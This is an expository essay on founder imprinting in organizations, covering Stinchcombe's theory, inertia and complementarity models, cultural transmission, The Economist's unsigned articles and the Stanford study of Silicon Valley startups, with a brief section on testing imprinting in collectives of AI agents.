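# Founder imprinting: how founding conditions persist in organizations and in AI collectives

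## What imprinting means and how it can be recognized

Founder imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of its founders or surroundings during a short formative period and keeps them after conditions change. The word comes from the study of animal behaviour. A newly hatched gosling, for example, attaches itself to the first moving creature it sees and stays attached. Scholars of organizations borrowed the term for a similar pattern in firms and other institutions, where habits from the first years sometimes persist after everyone who formed them has gone.

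The London weekly The Economist, whose articles carry no bylines, is a small, well-documented case. James Wilson, who founded the paper in 1843 and edited it until his death in 1860 (Schneller 2023), wrote almost all of the first few issues himself, and wrote them as "we". Early newspapers often left articles unsigned to make their staffs look larger, according to the account of its editorial practices that The Economist had on its website in 2021. Other papers have since adopted bylines, but in February 2026 Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* still described a house style with no bylines and a single voice. Anonymity originally let Wilson sound like several writers, but the editors now value it because it gives the paper's many writers a shared voice.

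The practice is also loosening. The Economist's journalists appear under their own names in audio and video, and in October 2025 it launched a video show built around 10 to 15 of them, which *How The Economist captures the young generation in the age of AI* calls a major departure. Still, its articles remain unsigned more than 160 years after the founder's death. It is harder to tell whether that makes the practice an imprint, because a habit can last for reasons that have little to do with how it began.

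### Stinchcombe's observation

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe set out the underlying idea in a 1965 chapter for a handbook of organization research. He observed that different kinds of organization arose in different periods, and that the structure of each kind still reflects the period in which it arose.

His explanation starts from what people at a given time know how to organize. In the version in his selected papers, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), he calls this the social technology of the period. Founders can build only what the available law, labour and money allow, so organizations that need a certain form tend to appear once that form becomes possible. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a podcast's summary of the chapter, lists the conditions he thought made forms differ: the economy and technology of the time,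 the elites who control the resources a new organization needs, and its ties to the labour market. The form then stays roughly the same, partly because it works and partly because people come to see it as the proper way to do things.

Stinchcombe's example is urban construction. Before the industrial revolution, builders in European cities already used specialized craft workers, subcontractors divided by craft, and contracts with their customers. This arrangement needed dense settlement, courts that would enforce contracts, wage labourers who could move between employers, and guild-like bodies that took over the training of craftsmen from families. Agrarian societies mostly lacked these things. The craft form survived into the industrial age, according to Stinchcombe, both because it suits the problems of building and because tradition and vested interests protect it. To the extent that the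 first reason holds, history explains rather little of its survival, because a builder who had never heard of guilds might arrive at the same form today.

His claim is also more about kinds of organization than individual organizations. A construction company that opened last year has the craft form too, but its founders copied it from other construction companies rather than developing it in a preindustrial city. Much of the later research examines whether individual firms still show the effects of their own first years. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other, because a form can persist across an industry when each new firm copies it, even if no single firm keeps its early features for long.

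### A definition in three parts

In a 2013 review, the management scholars Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting in a way that later work has largely adopted. Their definition requires a sensitive period, a limited time when the organization is unusually open to lasting influence. During this period, the organization must develop characteristics that reflect prominent features of its surroundings, and those characteristics must persist even after the surroundings change significantly.

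Each part of the definition rules out some practices. A practice that developed slowly over forty years is not an imprint, because it did not form during a sensitive period. Nor is a practice that matches nothing in the founding conditions (the people, ideas, structures and environment present at the start), even if it is old. Persistence requires the organization to remain stable while its surroundings change, so a firm that has kept its ways for fifty years in an unchanging market has not yet met this requirement.

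Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for sensitive periods after founding. They count any transition in which an organization becomes open to influence, so it can acquire new imprints later. *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) summarizes what researchers expect to happen to the old ones. An imprint may persist with a new function, as unsigned articles did at The Economist. It may also grow stronger as people commit further to it, decay under new managers or poor results, or merge with a later imprint into something new.

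This flexibility is realistic, but if any turbulent year can count as a sensitive period, a researcher who finds a durable feature can nearly always find a turbulent year to credit for it. The idea has explanatory value only if the researcher specifies the period, and why they expect openness during it, before looking at what lasted.

### The founder and the founding environment

An imprint can come from the people who started the organization or from the world in which they started it. Stinchcombe stressed the influence of "social structure", by which he meant any stable characteristic of the society outside the organization. Favero and colleagues object that many of his successors write as if the environment shaped organizations automatically, which leaves out people's choices. They draw on Victoria Johnson's study of the founding of the Paris Opera, in which the founder selected and combined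 elements of his surroundings while powerful outsiders supported or thwarted his choices. They extend the point to later years, when founders defend their way of seeing the business and other members press for alternatives. On this view, whether an imprint persists depends on the outcome of that contest, which the founder's side can lose.

The Economist shows the influence of both its founder, Wilson, and his surroundings. Wilson left its articles unsigned, as many publications did in the 1840s, so another founder might have done the same. Free trade was more of a personal cause for Wilson, whom Schneller describes as an ardent free trader. The paper began by opposing Britain's corn laws, which kept grain prices high by limiting imports, and it still supports free trade. But free trade was also an active political cause in 1843, and we cannot tell from one paper with one founder how much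 came from Wilson and how much from the London around him.

Comparing organizations can help separate the founders' influence from the environment's. If founders with different ideas start firms in the same place and years, their environment is roughly the same, so lasting differences between the firms suggest the founders' influence. The Stanford study of Silicon Valley startups uses this design to compare firms whose founders had different "blueprints", or ideas of how to attract, select and coordinate people. The reverse design compares firms started in different decades by founders with similar ideas, where lasting differences suggest the environment's influence.

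### Inertia and path dependence

Imprinting is often confused with two related ideas. The first is structural inertia, the tendency of an organization's core features to change more slowly than its environment. A feature can be inert whatever its origin, so a reporting system that a firm adopted in its fortieth year can be as inert as one from its first month. An imprint needs some inertia to last, but calling a feature an imprint also makes a claim about when it arrived and what it reflected.

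An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, often through self-reinforcing steps. Suppose a young firm happens to win a hospital as a customer, hires people who know hospitals, wins more hospitals because of them, and ends up as a medical supplier. Early accidents mattered greatly, but nothing in the founders or their surroundings pointed towards medicine, and the decisive accident could equally have come in the firm's tenth year. Kipping and Üsdiken, in *History in Organization and Management Theory*, group imprinting and path dependence as theories that make the past part of the model itself, not just a source of data. The two can also combine, since self-reinforcing steps might help an imprint last. Formal models of why early features persist describe how this happens.

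Imprinting, inertia and path dependence differ in what an observer would need to know to predict an organization's present structure. Under imprinting, the founding conditions help predict it even decades later. Inertia alone makes last year's structure a good guide to this year's, whatever its source. Under path dependence, the observer needs to know the sequence of events since the founding, and two organizations with identical beginnings may become very different.

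### Four other explanations for a feature that lasts

The simplest alternative to imprinting is that a company still follows its founder's ideas because the founder still runs it. Favero and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Nelson of firms after their stock-market listing, in which founders had more influence where they had stayed on as chief executive. They also cite 1989 work by Boeker, in which the persistence of a firm's first strategy depended partly on how much of the company the founding managers still owned. Young companies therefore give weak evidence of imprinting, even when their early and later shapes are strongly correlated. To rule out the founder's continued influence, an observer has to see the feature continue after the founder has given up the job, the board seat and the shares. A founder's death is better evidence than a resignation, because founders may resign precisely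 when the firm is turning away from their ideas. Wilson's death rules out this explanation for The Economist.

A feature may instead persist because its original cause still operates. A firm that put its engineers in charge because its customers were engineers, and that still sells to engineers, is responding to the present. We can rule out this explanation if the cause changed at a known date and the feature remained long afterward. Stinchcombe's builders are a weak example by this test, since modern cities still have dense settlement, enforceable contracts and mobile wage labour. The Economist's unsigned articles are a stronger one, because its founder wrote nearly everything himself and had a motive to conceal how small his staff was, which no longer applies to a newsroom of 300.

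Selection can produce the same appearance even if no organization resisted pressure to change. If firms that lacked a feature, or dropped it, went out of business, every surviving old firm will have it. This danger is greatest around founding, because new forms of organization face a high risk of failure, which Stinchcombe called the "liability of newness". To rule out selection, researchers need records of a whole founding generation, including the organizations that died. They can then check whether those without the feature failed faster, and whether individual survivors kept their early features when change would have been safe. Newspapers that adopted bylines did not all perish, which counts against selection in the case of anonymity. But The Economist is itself a hand-picked survivor, which writers on the subject notice because its habit is old and odd. Favero and colleagues quote a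 complaint by Kipping and Üsdiken that fits such cases, that imprinting studies often look back from the present to "a kind of stylized past".

Last, the feature may still be the best choice. If managers reconsider a practice every year and keep it because it is still right, it is not an imprint. Two kinds of evidence would rule this out. The first is that the organization does measurably worse than comparable ones because of the feature and keeps it anyway. The second is that people who start the same kind of organization today, for the same purposes and customers, regularly choose something else, in which case the old organization's choice is partly due to its age. At The Economist the evidence is mixed. Nearly all other publications sign their articles, which suggests that a new weekly would too. But the editors regard anonymity as part of the brand, and a brand built over 180 years may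 be worth keeping even if no newcomer would try to build one like it. The practice passes the tests on the founder and the original cause, probably passes the one on selection, and does not clearly pass this one.

### The same question for groups of AI agents

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that normally stay the same while the model is in use. An agent is a language model that a developer has set up to pursue a goal, for instance by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Before its task, an agent receives standing instructions called a system prompt. A scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, roles and a sequence of steps. An agent usually keeps nothing from one session to the next, so anything it passes on has to go into a shared record,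 meaning text or files that outlast the agents that wrote them and that later agents read. An AI collective is a group of agents that work together or act on a shared record.

Only some groups of AI agents resemble organizations. Stinchcombe (2000), in *Social structure and organizations*, a reprint of the 1965 chapter, defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. He excludes arrangements for a single short-run purpose, such as a candidate's campaign committee. A dozen agents that a developer starts for one afternoon's job resemble a campaign committee. Agents that maintain a body of software for months, with new ones taking over from old, come closer to his definition, although it is debatable whether they have social relations.

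For an AI collective, the question is whether the first prompts, scaffolds and design choices leave features that persist after someone has changed those conditions and replaced the agents, and whether those features resist correction. The same four rival explanations apply here. The developer who wrote the first instructions may still be adjusting them. The original system prompt may still be in force, in which case following it is not imprinting. Developers may have deleted the groups that went wrong. A way of working may also persist simply because it is good. Persistence after members are replaced is also weaker evidence of imprinting than in a firm, because a new agent with the same weights has the same tendencies as the one it replaces and may repeat its behaviour without having inherited anything.

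Unlike a historian of The Economist, an experimenter can start many collectives that differ only in their first conditions, later give them all the same prompt, model, scaffold and task, and see whether they still behave differently. Such a difference would be hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its past even when present conditions are the same. The shared record makes this result harder to interpret. If the founding instruction is still in a file that every new agent opens, the original cause has only moved from the prompt to the file. The evidence for an imprint is stronger if the pattern continues in what later agents write and do for themselves after someone has removed the instruction.

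## Models of why early features last

A founding feature can outlast an organization's founders only if it is hard to drop or new members keep acquiring it. Some theorists have modelled why changing an established feature can be dangerous or unprofitable, and others have modelled how it passes from one generation of members to the next.

### Selection for reliability

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that inertia is a by-product of survival. Customers, investors and courts prefer organizations that perform consistently and can account for their decisions. A hospital, for example, may have to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. An organization can meet these demands only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. The structure stays stable because the organization has standard routines and its members come to take its arrangements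 for granted. But this also makes the structure hard to change, so the organizations that survive because they are reliable tend to be rigid as well.

Kelly and Amburgey (1991) draw this argument as a causal chain from routines to reproducible structure to inertia. Inertia makes an organization less likely to try to change its core, and trying raises its risk of failure. The risk comes from the transition, when people have given up the old routines but have not yet mastered the new ones. During this time the organization again faces something like Stinchcombe's liability of newness, so it can fail in the second year of a change that would have helped it after ten.

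Selection of this kind can make a population more rigid even if no firm in it changes. Suppose an industry starts with 50 rigid firms and 50 flexible ones, and that 5% of the rigid firms and 10% of the flexible ones fail each year. After ten years, about 30 rigid firms and 17 flexible ones are left, so the rigid share has risen from 50% to 63%. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived the general result that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The effect is stronger where organizations are intricate and people cannot easily see how the parts connect, because a change in one unit then tends to force further, unplanned changes.

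Hannan and Freeman (1984) ranked four core features of an organization from hardest to easiest to change: its stated goals, form of authority, core technology (including employees' skills) and marketing strategy. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) repeated the list in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, but described it as running "in descending order of flexibility", which would make goals the easiest to change. If the 1984 ranking is right, a founder's mission should generally outlast the founder's marketing strategy.

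The original example was a university, which replaces its textbooks constantly but would find it extremely hard to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training. The curriculum governs how the university distributes its resources and is part of what people think the university is. The 2006 paper by Hannan and colleagues develops the point about identity, arguing that employees and outsiders expect an organization to have certain features, and that a change that violates those expectations can confuse or anger them even if it disrupts no routine. This could explain why some features last even though they would be very easy to change. The Economist could print its writers' names with little disruption to its work, so if inertia keeps them anonymous, it probably comes from what editors and readers expect.

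Researchers have studied newspapers, hospitals, wineries, airlines and many other kinds of organization to test whether core changes are dangerous. Hannan and colleagues, who tested this on changes to founders' employment blueprints, report that most researchers, though not all, interpret their results as support. However, these results concern inertia in general. Hannan and Freeman's theory explains imprints only if we also assume that most organizations settle their core features at the start and rarely reconsider them.

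The argument also depends on selection being strong and reasonably accurate. A public agency that cannot go bankrupt may keep or drop its early features without much effect on its survival, and in a market that rewards novelty more than consistency, rigid firms might be the ones that fail. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) adds that selection acts on current performance, so it can remove organizations that are still adapting and would have done well later. Selection can also be slow. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of papers on evolutionary theories of strategy points out that organizations take time to appear and fail, so the mix at any moment may differ from the one that selection would eventually produce.

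### Practices that fit together

A firm may also keep an early practice because its other practices depend on it. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) explain in *The Road Taken* that heavy training makes it more valuable for a startup to screen applicants carefully and discourage workers from leaving. Training is worth less if the firm gives it to unsuitable people, or if trained workers take their skills to a competitor. Economists call such practices complementary because each one raises the value of the others.

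The table below gives invented payoffs for a firm that can adopt any of three practices: heavy training, careful screening, and measures to reduce turnover.

| Practices in place | Payoff at founding | After a moderate change in the market | After a severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Any one | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any two | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 100 | 55 | 30 |

Suppose that each year the firm makes the single change that would raise its payoff the most, or no change if every option would lower it. If its founders began with two of the practices, it adds the third and earns 100. If they began with only one, it drops that practice and earns 60. It then stays at 60, even though it could earn 100 with all three practices, because adding each of the first two would lower its payoff by 10.

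If the market changes and the full set earns only 55, the firm with all three practices would do better with none, which earns 60. Yet it keeps them, because dropping any one would reduce its payoff to 40. This meets the strictest test of an imprint, since two firms face the same market and one does worse because of a choice its founders made under earlier conditions. The imprint disappears if the market changes severely enough. Once the full set earns only 30, dropping one practice raises the payoff to 40, dropping a second raises it to 50, and the firm ends up with none. It could also have got there earlier by dropping all three at once.

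Daniel Levinthal's 1997 paper *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* studies the same problem with many more choices. His model, adapted from evolutionary biology, describes an organization as a list of yes-or-no attributes. How much each attribute contributes to performance can depend on some of the others. We can picture each combination of attributes as a location on a map, with its performance as the height of the ground. An organization starts at one location and looks for higher ground, mainly by changing one attribute at a time.

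If the attributes do not interact, the landscape has a single peak. Every organization can climb to it from any starting point, so founding conditions have no lasting effect. If the attributes do interact, the landscape is rugged, meaning it has many peaks. In the extreme case, changing one attribute gives the organization a new, random level of performance. An organization with ten attributes has 1,024 possible forms, and each form has ten neighbours that differ from it in one attribute. A form is a peak if it performs better than all ten neighbours, which happens with probability 1/11, so the landscape has about 93 peaks on average.

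Levinthal found that an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form when there is more than one peak, because the starting point influences which peak the organization finds. The nearest peak may be a poor one. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) emphasize that local search, even when combined with selection, can leave an organization very far from the best available form.

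In Levinthal's model, tightly coupled organizations, whose attributes interact strongly, fail at high rates when conditions change. Those that successfully make a "reorientation", a change to many attributes together, are much more likely to survive. Loosely coupled organizations gain no such advantage from reorientation because they can adapt piece by piece. So where a founder's practices depend heavily on one another, we should expect some firms to keep the whole set, some to replace it all at once, and many to fail. Independent practices should more often fade gradually.

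Some evidence suggests that real practices complement each other. Baron and colleagues cite a study of steel production lines by Ichniowski and others, in which adopting a new personnel practice raised productivity more when related practices were already in place or were adopted at the same time. But they also describe reasons for consistency that have little to do with payoffs. Managers may be uncomfortable telling employees that they are trustworthy while monitoring them closely. Founders who are old friends may find it hard to keep a formal distance from their staff. If that is why a firm's practices match, changing one of them might make people uneasy without lowering profits, and the payoff table would be the wrong explanation for why the practices last.

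Levinthal's result also depends on the assumption that managers know little about combinations of practices very different from their own. A real chief executive can visit a successful rival, hire its managers and copy its whole system. Outside observers, for their part, rarely know the payoffs of combinations that a firm has never tried, so they usually can't tell whether a firm that refuses to change any single practice is stuck on a low peak because of its history or is already on the highest one.

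### Recruitment and socialization

Complementarity and selection explain why an organization might resist change, but not how new members come to behave as the founders did. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll addressed this in 1991 with a computer simulation of how culture passes through an organization. Their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021) builds on the same kind of model, which combines hiring, socialization and employee turnover.

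Each simulated member has a level of enculturation, which measures how fully that person has absorbed the organization's culture. Hiring sets newcomers' initial levels, socialization changes members' levels over time, and turnover determines who leaves. Harrison and Carroll ran the simulation many times under different conditions to examine what happens to a culture when an organization grows, shrinks or merges with another. They found that hiring, departures and growth play a central role, and that modelling them gives results that a study of socialization alone would miss.

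An organization with an excellent training programme could still lose its culture if it hired faster than it could train. Hiring only people who already shared the culture could preserve it for decades, even if training were weak. Even turnover can protect a culture if the people who leave are mostly those who never fitted in.

These results depend on who influences whom. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, by Carroll and Harrison, describes a version in which every member has some influence on every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how culturally similar the two people are. That is plausible for a startup of fifteen people in one room. In a company of ten thousand, most employees never meet, so a department could develop its own ways while the company average barely moved. Enculturation is also a single number, so the model can represent how strong a culture is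 but not changes in its content. Employees might remain fully committed to "the founder's way" while their idea of what that means changes.

### How fast would a trait fade?

A much simpler calculation shows how a trait can persist after everyone who started it has left. It is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are not estimates for any real organization.

Let x be the share of members who have a founding trait, such as a habit of putting every decision in writing. Let q be the trait's outside level, meaning the share of people who would have it without the organization's influence. Each year a share d of the members leaves at random, and an equal number of newcomers arrives. With probability s, which we can call fidelity, a newcomer learns from a randomly chosen member and therefore acquires the trait with probability x. Otherwise the newcomer has the trait with probability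 q, like anyone else. The share in the following year, x′, is then

x′ = (1 − d)x + d[sx + (1 − s)q]

Subtracting q from both sides and collecting the terms gives

x′ − q = [1 − d(1 − s)](x − q)

The founding accounts for x − q, the trait's excess over its outside level. Each year this excess shrinks to 1 − d(1 − s) times its previous value, so it halves in ln 2 / −ln[1 − d(1 − s)] years.

| Fidelity s | Half-life if 20% leave each year | Half-life if 40% leave each year |
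|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.9 | 34 years | 17 years |
| 0.95 | 69 years | 34 years |

The rate of fading depends on d(1 − s), the share of the organization replaced each year by newcomers who do not learn its ways. In a firm of 100 people with 20% turnover, 20 people join every year. Two of them do not learn from the existing members if fidelity is 0.9, and ten do not if it is 0.5. Suppose 90% of the founding members had the trait and its level outside the firm is 10%. After 34 years, about one in 2,000 of the founding members would still be there, but half of the firm would have the trait if fidelity were 0.9, compared with about 12% if it were 0.5.

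Growth speeds up the fading because it adds newcomers. If a firm loses 20% of its members in a year and also doubles in size, newcomers make up 60% of it by year's end. At a fidelity of 0.5, the excess falls by 30% that year, compared with 10% in a year without growth. A young company that doubles every year could lose most of its founder's influence before it is five years old, unless it socializes newcomers well.

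As long as fidelity is below 1, the excess in this model eventually shrinks to almost nothing. A permanent imprint needs some further process, but some processes make a trait last without making it an imprint. Suppose that 25% of people without the trait leave each year, compared with 15% of those with it, while fidelity is 0.9 and the outside level is 10%. The trait then settles at about 85% of members. But it reaches that level from any starting point, even in a firm where almost nobody had it at the founding. The trait is therefore not an imprint, because it lasts through current differences in who leaves rather than through founding conditions.

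The result is different if whichever side is in the minority leaves at the higher rate. A firm that began with a clear majority in favour of written decisions again settles at about 85% in favour, but one that began with a clear minority in favour settles at about 1%, even though both have the same rules and recruit from the same people. The founding has a permanent effect here, so the firms would show hysteresis. A tendency to copy the majority can also make the effect permanent, and the conformity equation for AI agents describes one such case.

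The calculation assumes that a founder has no more influence than any other member, and that long-serving members are as likely to leave as recent recruits. If newcomers mostly copy senior people, and senior people rarely leave, a trait will last longer than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out written rules, which could preserve a trait after every member had stopped believing in it. But a new chief executive who dislikes the trait could end it in a month, which random turnover would not do.

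### Founders' shared memory

In these models, founders matter only because they came first. Peter Bryant, a scholar of entrepreneurship, thinks that founding a company together also changes what people remember, and that this makes their early choices last unusually long. *Imprinting by Design* (Bryant, 2014) combines two ideas from psychology. Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life. Transactive memory is the way people in a group rely on each other to remember things, so that each person needs to know only who remembers the rest.

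The psychologist Daniel Wegner distinguished two forms of transactive memory. In the differentiated form, members hold different information. One person might remember exactly what a meeting decided, while the others remember only whom to ask. In the integrative form, members hold the same information, such as the fact that the meeting took place and why it mattered. The shared information organizes the rest, and in a mature group it has considerable influence over which details people store and recall.

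In Bryant's account, founders already have stories about their own lives before the company exists, often about taking risks and working independently. As they build the company, they retell and adjust these stories together, and each person's version reinforces the others'. They come to share a memory of who they are and how the venture came about. Deep memories of this kind are fairly stable, so the values and goals they support become stable too. If founders remember their company as the work of rebels who ignored customers' advice, the company may later find it hard to imagine listening to customers.

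Bryant concludes that founders could shape this memory deliberately. If they come to remember the early years as a series of experiments and changes of plan, the company might inherit a readiness to adapt. An imprint could then make an organization more flexible, whereas Hannan and Freeman's theory associates lasting structure with rigidity.

Bryant's argument is conceptual, and Bryant does not test it on actual ventures. It also seems stronger for the years when the founders are present than for the years after they leave. Later employees can learn the story of the founding but cannot remember it as part of their own lives. Once the founders are gone, only the story remains, and its survival depends on recruitment and socialization, as it does for any other part of the culture. The differentiated part of the founders' memory is even more fragile. If only one founder knew why the company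 refused a certain contract, that knowledge is lost when they leave unless someone has written it down. On this account, an imprint should fade when founders leave early, when they disagree about what happened, or when newcomers hear the story too rarely to adopt it.

### Applying the models to real organizations

These models show that early features could last for the reasons they describe, but not that any particular feature did. An old firm might still have its founder's personnel practices because competitors that changed theirs failed, because the practices support each other, or because each cohort taught them to the next. All three explanations could be true at once, and observing the firm only once, in old age, would not distinguish between them.

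Observations of change are more useful, because the mechanisms imply different patterns. If practices are complementary, a firm that replaces one of them should do worse until it has replaced the others, and then recover. If change is dangerous because it disrupts routines, even a well-matched change should be risky at first and become safer as people learn the new work. A trait that depends on socialization should weaken after a burst of hiring, while one that depends on the founders' memories should weaken when the founders leave, even if few others leave with them. Researchers need dated records of practices, hiring and departures to see these differences.

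Even good records may cover too few years. With 20% turnover, a trait keeps 82% of its excess after ten years if fidelity is 0.9, and 90% if it is 0.95. Surveys of company culture are seldom precise enough to distinguish 82% from 90%, or either from no fading at all. Yet at a fidelity of 0.9, the trait will lose almost all of its excess within two centuries. A ten-year study can therefore detect strong early persistence, but it provides little evidence about whether the founding will still matter after several generations of employees.

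## The Stanford study of Silicon Valley startups

In 1994 James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford University started the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. With Diane Burton and others, they wanted to find out whether founders' first ideas about managing people still shaped their companies years later. The firms were in related industries and operated in roughly the same years. They hired from the same labour market and dealt with much the same laws, investors and lawyers. These similarities help to separate the founders' influence from that of their surroundings.

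### Choosing and interviewing the firms

The study included only firms that were at most ten years old, because the researchers doubted that people could reliably recall anything much older. Firms also needed at least ten employees, since smaller ones have little use for formal personnel policies. They made computer hardware or software, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors, or medical and biological products.

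Two commercial directories listed 676 Silicon Valley startups in 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the researchers wrote to 250 of them and 109 agreed to take part. Another 64 joined in 1995, and the typical firm was six years old at the first visit. Later additions brought the total to 177 independent companies.

Trained students interviewed each firm's chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe how the company began. The interviewers asked this founder whether they had started out with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the chief executive the same question about the present. Baron and colleagues reported in 1996 that, among the first 100 firms, about two-thirds of the founders could describe some kind of blueprint, and almost half had a very clear one. Others rejected the idea, including one who said that "models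 are a source of failure for start-ups."

The researchers then followed the firms through news archives and stock-market databases until June 2001, which gave them up to seven years of information on survival and share prices. They had much less evidence on blueprints. For each firm, they compared one founder's memory of the beginning with one chief executive's account of the present, and they could not tell when any change between the two had happened.

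### The five blueprints

Two senior researchers read the transcripts and classified each answer on three dimensions. The first was what would attach employees to the company. Some founders hoped for a family feeling, which the researchers called "love". One of them fondly recalled Bill Hewlett, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, flipping hamburgers at the company picnic. Others relied on interesting work or on pay. The second dimension was whether the founder hired for present skills, long-term potential or fit with colleagues. The third was what would coordinate and control the work: peers and company culture, professional norms, formal procedures, or the boss's direct oversight.

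Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control make 36 possible combinations. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, found that 88 of the 154 founders whose answers the researchers could classify fit one of five combinations.

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Coordination and control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
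| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional norms | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

Nearly all the other founders differed from at least one of these five blueprints on only one dimension. The 1996 report used four blueprints, with a single "factory" type in place of bureaucracy and autocracy.

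We would expect this clustering if the three choices complement each other. A founder who wants colleagues to supervise one another, for example, has good reason to hire people who fit in. But founders may also have copied whole systems they already knew. The star blueprint resembles a university department, and 42% of the firms in medical technology and research began with it, compared with under 2% of the rest. In the 1996 sample, five-sixths of the firms that listed founders' relatives or friends as key partners had the commitment blueprint, compared with fewer than 30% of all firms. A blueprint therefore depends partly on the founder's industry and circumstances, so the researchers controlled for industry when they estimated its effects.

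The researchers recorded interesting work, skills and peer control unless a founder or chief executive clearly favoured another option. Together, these three defaults make up the engineering blueprint, so some founders recorded as "engineering" may only have been vague. If a vague founder's successor gave a clear answer, the firm could appear to have changed its blueprint when it had not.

### What founders' blueprints predicted

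For the 1996 report, Baron and colleagues recorded when each firm introduced 25 personnel practices and documents, including job descriptions, training and profit sharing. They then estimated how quickly firms with different blueprints adopted each one. The founder's blueprint made a statistically significant difference to adoption speed for 18 of the 25, after controlling for industry, firm age and number of employees.

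Some of the differences are large. The coefficient for background checks on job applicants implies that commitment firms introduced them at nearly six times the rate of factory firms, which makes sense if a founder expects people to stay for years. Star firms introduced stock options at about three times the rate of factory firms, presumably because they depended on a few scientists whom competitors wanted to hire.

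However, all these comparisons use the factory blueprint as the baseline, and factory firms were slower to adopt almost every practice. The results therefore provide clearer evidence about founders who avoided formal personnel management than about whether each of the other blueprints produced its own set of practices. The number of employees also had a significant effect on 18 practices, and all of those effects were positive.

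The link between a founder's blueprint and the hiring of a personnel manager may partly reflect business strategy. Firms with the other three blueprints hired their first full-time personnel manager at eight or more times the rate of factory firms. But when the researchers also controlled for the founder's business strategy, the estimated effects fell by roughly half or more and were no longer statistically significant. Founders who planned to compete on low costs were slower to hire a personnel manager than those who planned to compete on technology, and they may have wanted to avoid the salary regardless of their views on managing people.

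A better test of imprinting compares how well the founder's original ideas and the current chief executive's ideas predict a company's present form. Baron and colleagues cite Burton's 1995 dissertation, which found that the founder's blueprint predicted firms' personnel practices in 1994 better than the chief executive's did, even though the chief executives had described their blueprints that same year.

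The researchers found a similar pattern in a 1999 paper on administrative intensity, which Burton describes as the amount of managerial and administrative overhead. A firm's overhead at the time of the interviews was strongly related to the blueprint its founder recalled, but unrelated to its chief executive's blueprint. Where the two had the same blueprint, it would predict overhead equally well whoever described it, so the difference must come from firms where they disagreed. In those firms, overhead matched the founder's ideas more closely.

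AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, a short summary of the 1999 paper, describes the paper's general argument as strong path dependence, and the researchers use the same term. "Imprinting" seems more exact here, since the founder's idea predicts the outcome by itself. But if a chief executive arrived a year before the interview, they would have had little time to add or remove managers, and the result could reflect a short delay in adjustment. Only later interviews could show whether the firm eventually came to match its new leader.

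### How many firms kept the founder's blueprint

In 94 of 156 firms (60%), the chief executive's blueprint was in the same category as the founder's. The table shows the counts that Hannan and colleagues published in 2006, in a different arrangement.

| Founder's blueprint | Firms | Chief executive in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 49 | 25 (51%) |
| Star | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 (64%) |
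| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| None of the five | 70 | 48 (69%) |
| All firms | 156 | 94 (60%) |

Pairing founders and chief executives at random would have produced about 46 matches among the 156 pairs, so the actual number of matches shows real continuity. But more than half of the matches are between people who had none of the five blueprints. Among the 86 founders with a blueprint, only 46, or 53%, had a chief executive who shared it. Bureaucracy gained the most, from 8 founders to 26 chief executives. Twelve of those 26 led firms that had begun with the engineering blueprint, and none led a firm that had begun with the commitment blueprint.

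These counts imply that 40% of firms changed, but Hannan and colleagues also state that 49% did. The groups in their statistical analysis contain 75 changed firms, or 48%, compared with 62 in the table. The most likely reason is that "none of the five" covers many different combinations, so a firm could change its blueprint by moving from one of these combinations to another and still stay in the same category. Thirteen such moves would account for the difference between 62 and 75. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, but *Labor Pains* records moves of this sort.

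Baron and colleagues' *Labor Pains* reports that 64% of firms with a founder still serving as chief executive showed no change on any of the three dimensions, compared with 24% of firms where someone else had taken over. Much of the apparent persistence may therefore come from founders who were still running their companies, some of whom may have answered both questions themselves.

Founders' influence may also have persisted in the firms outside the 24%. The interviews recorded what leaders thought, and a new leader can hold new ideas in a company that still works in the old way. The findings on personnel practices and overhead are better evidence of imprinting than the number of matching blueprints, because they concern the company itself.

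### Employees who left after a change

If employees value the way a company treats them, a new blueprint should drive some of them away. To test this, Baron and colleagues surveyed firms about their annual turnover from 1991 to 1995 and got usable figures from 101 of them. On average, 13% of employees left each year. Turnover was higher where the founder's and chief executive's blueprints differed on more dimensions, even after the researchers controlled for the firm's age, size, funding and changes of chief executive.

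The effect on turnover seems to be larger than the researchers report. Their statistical model predicts the square root of the turnover rate, and in its simplest version each changed dimension adds 0.66 to that root. For a firm that changed on all three dimensions, they multiply 0.66 by three and square the result, which gives an increase of 3.92 percentage points. But each predicted root has to be squared before subtracting. The root is 2.594 with no change and 4.574 with three changes, so predicted turnover rises from about 6.7% to about 20.9%, an increase of about 14 points.

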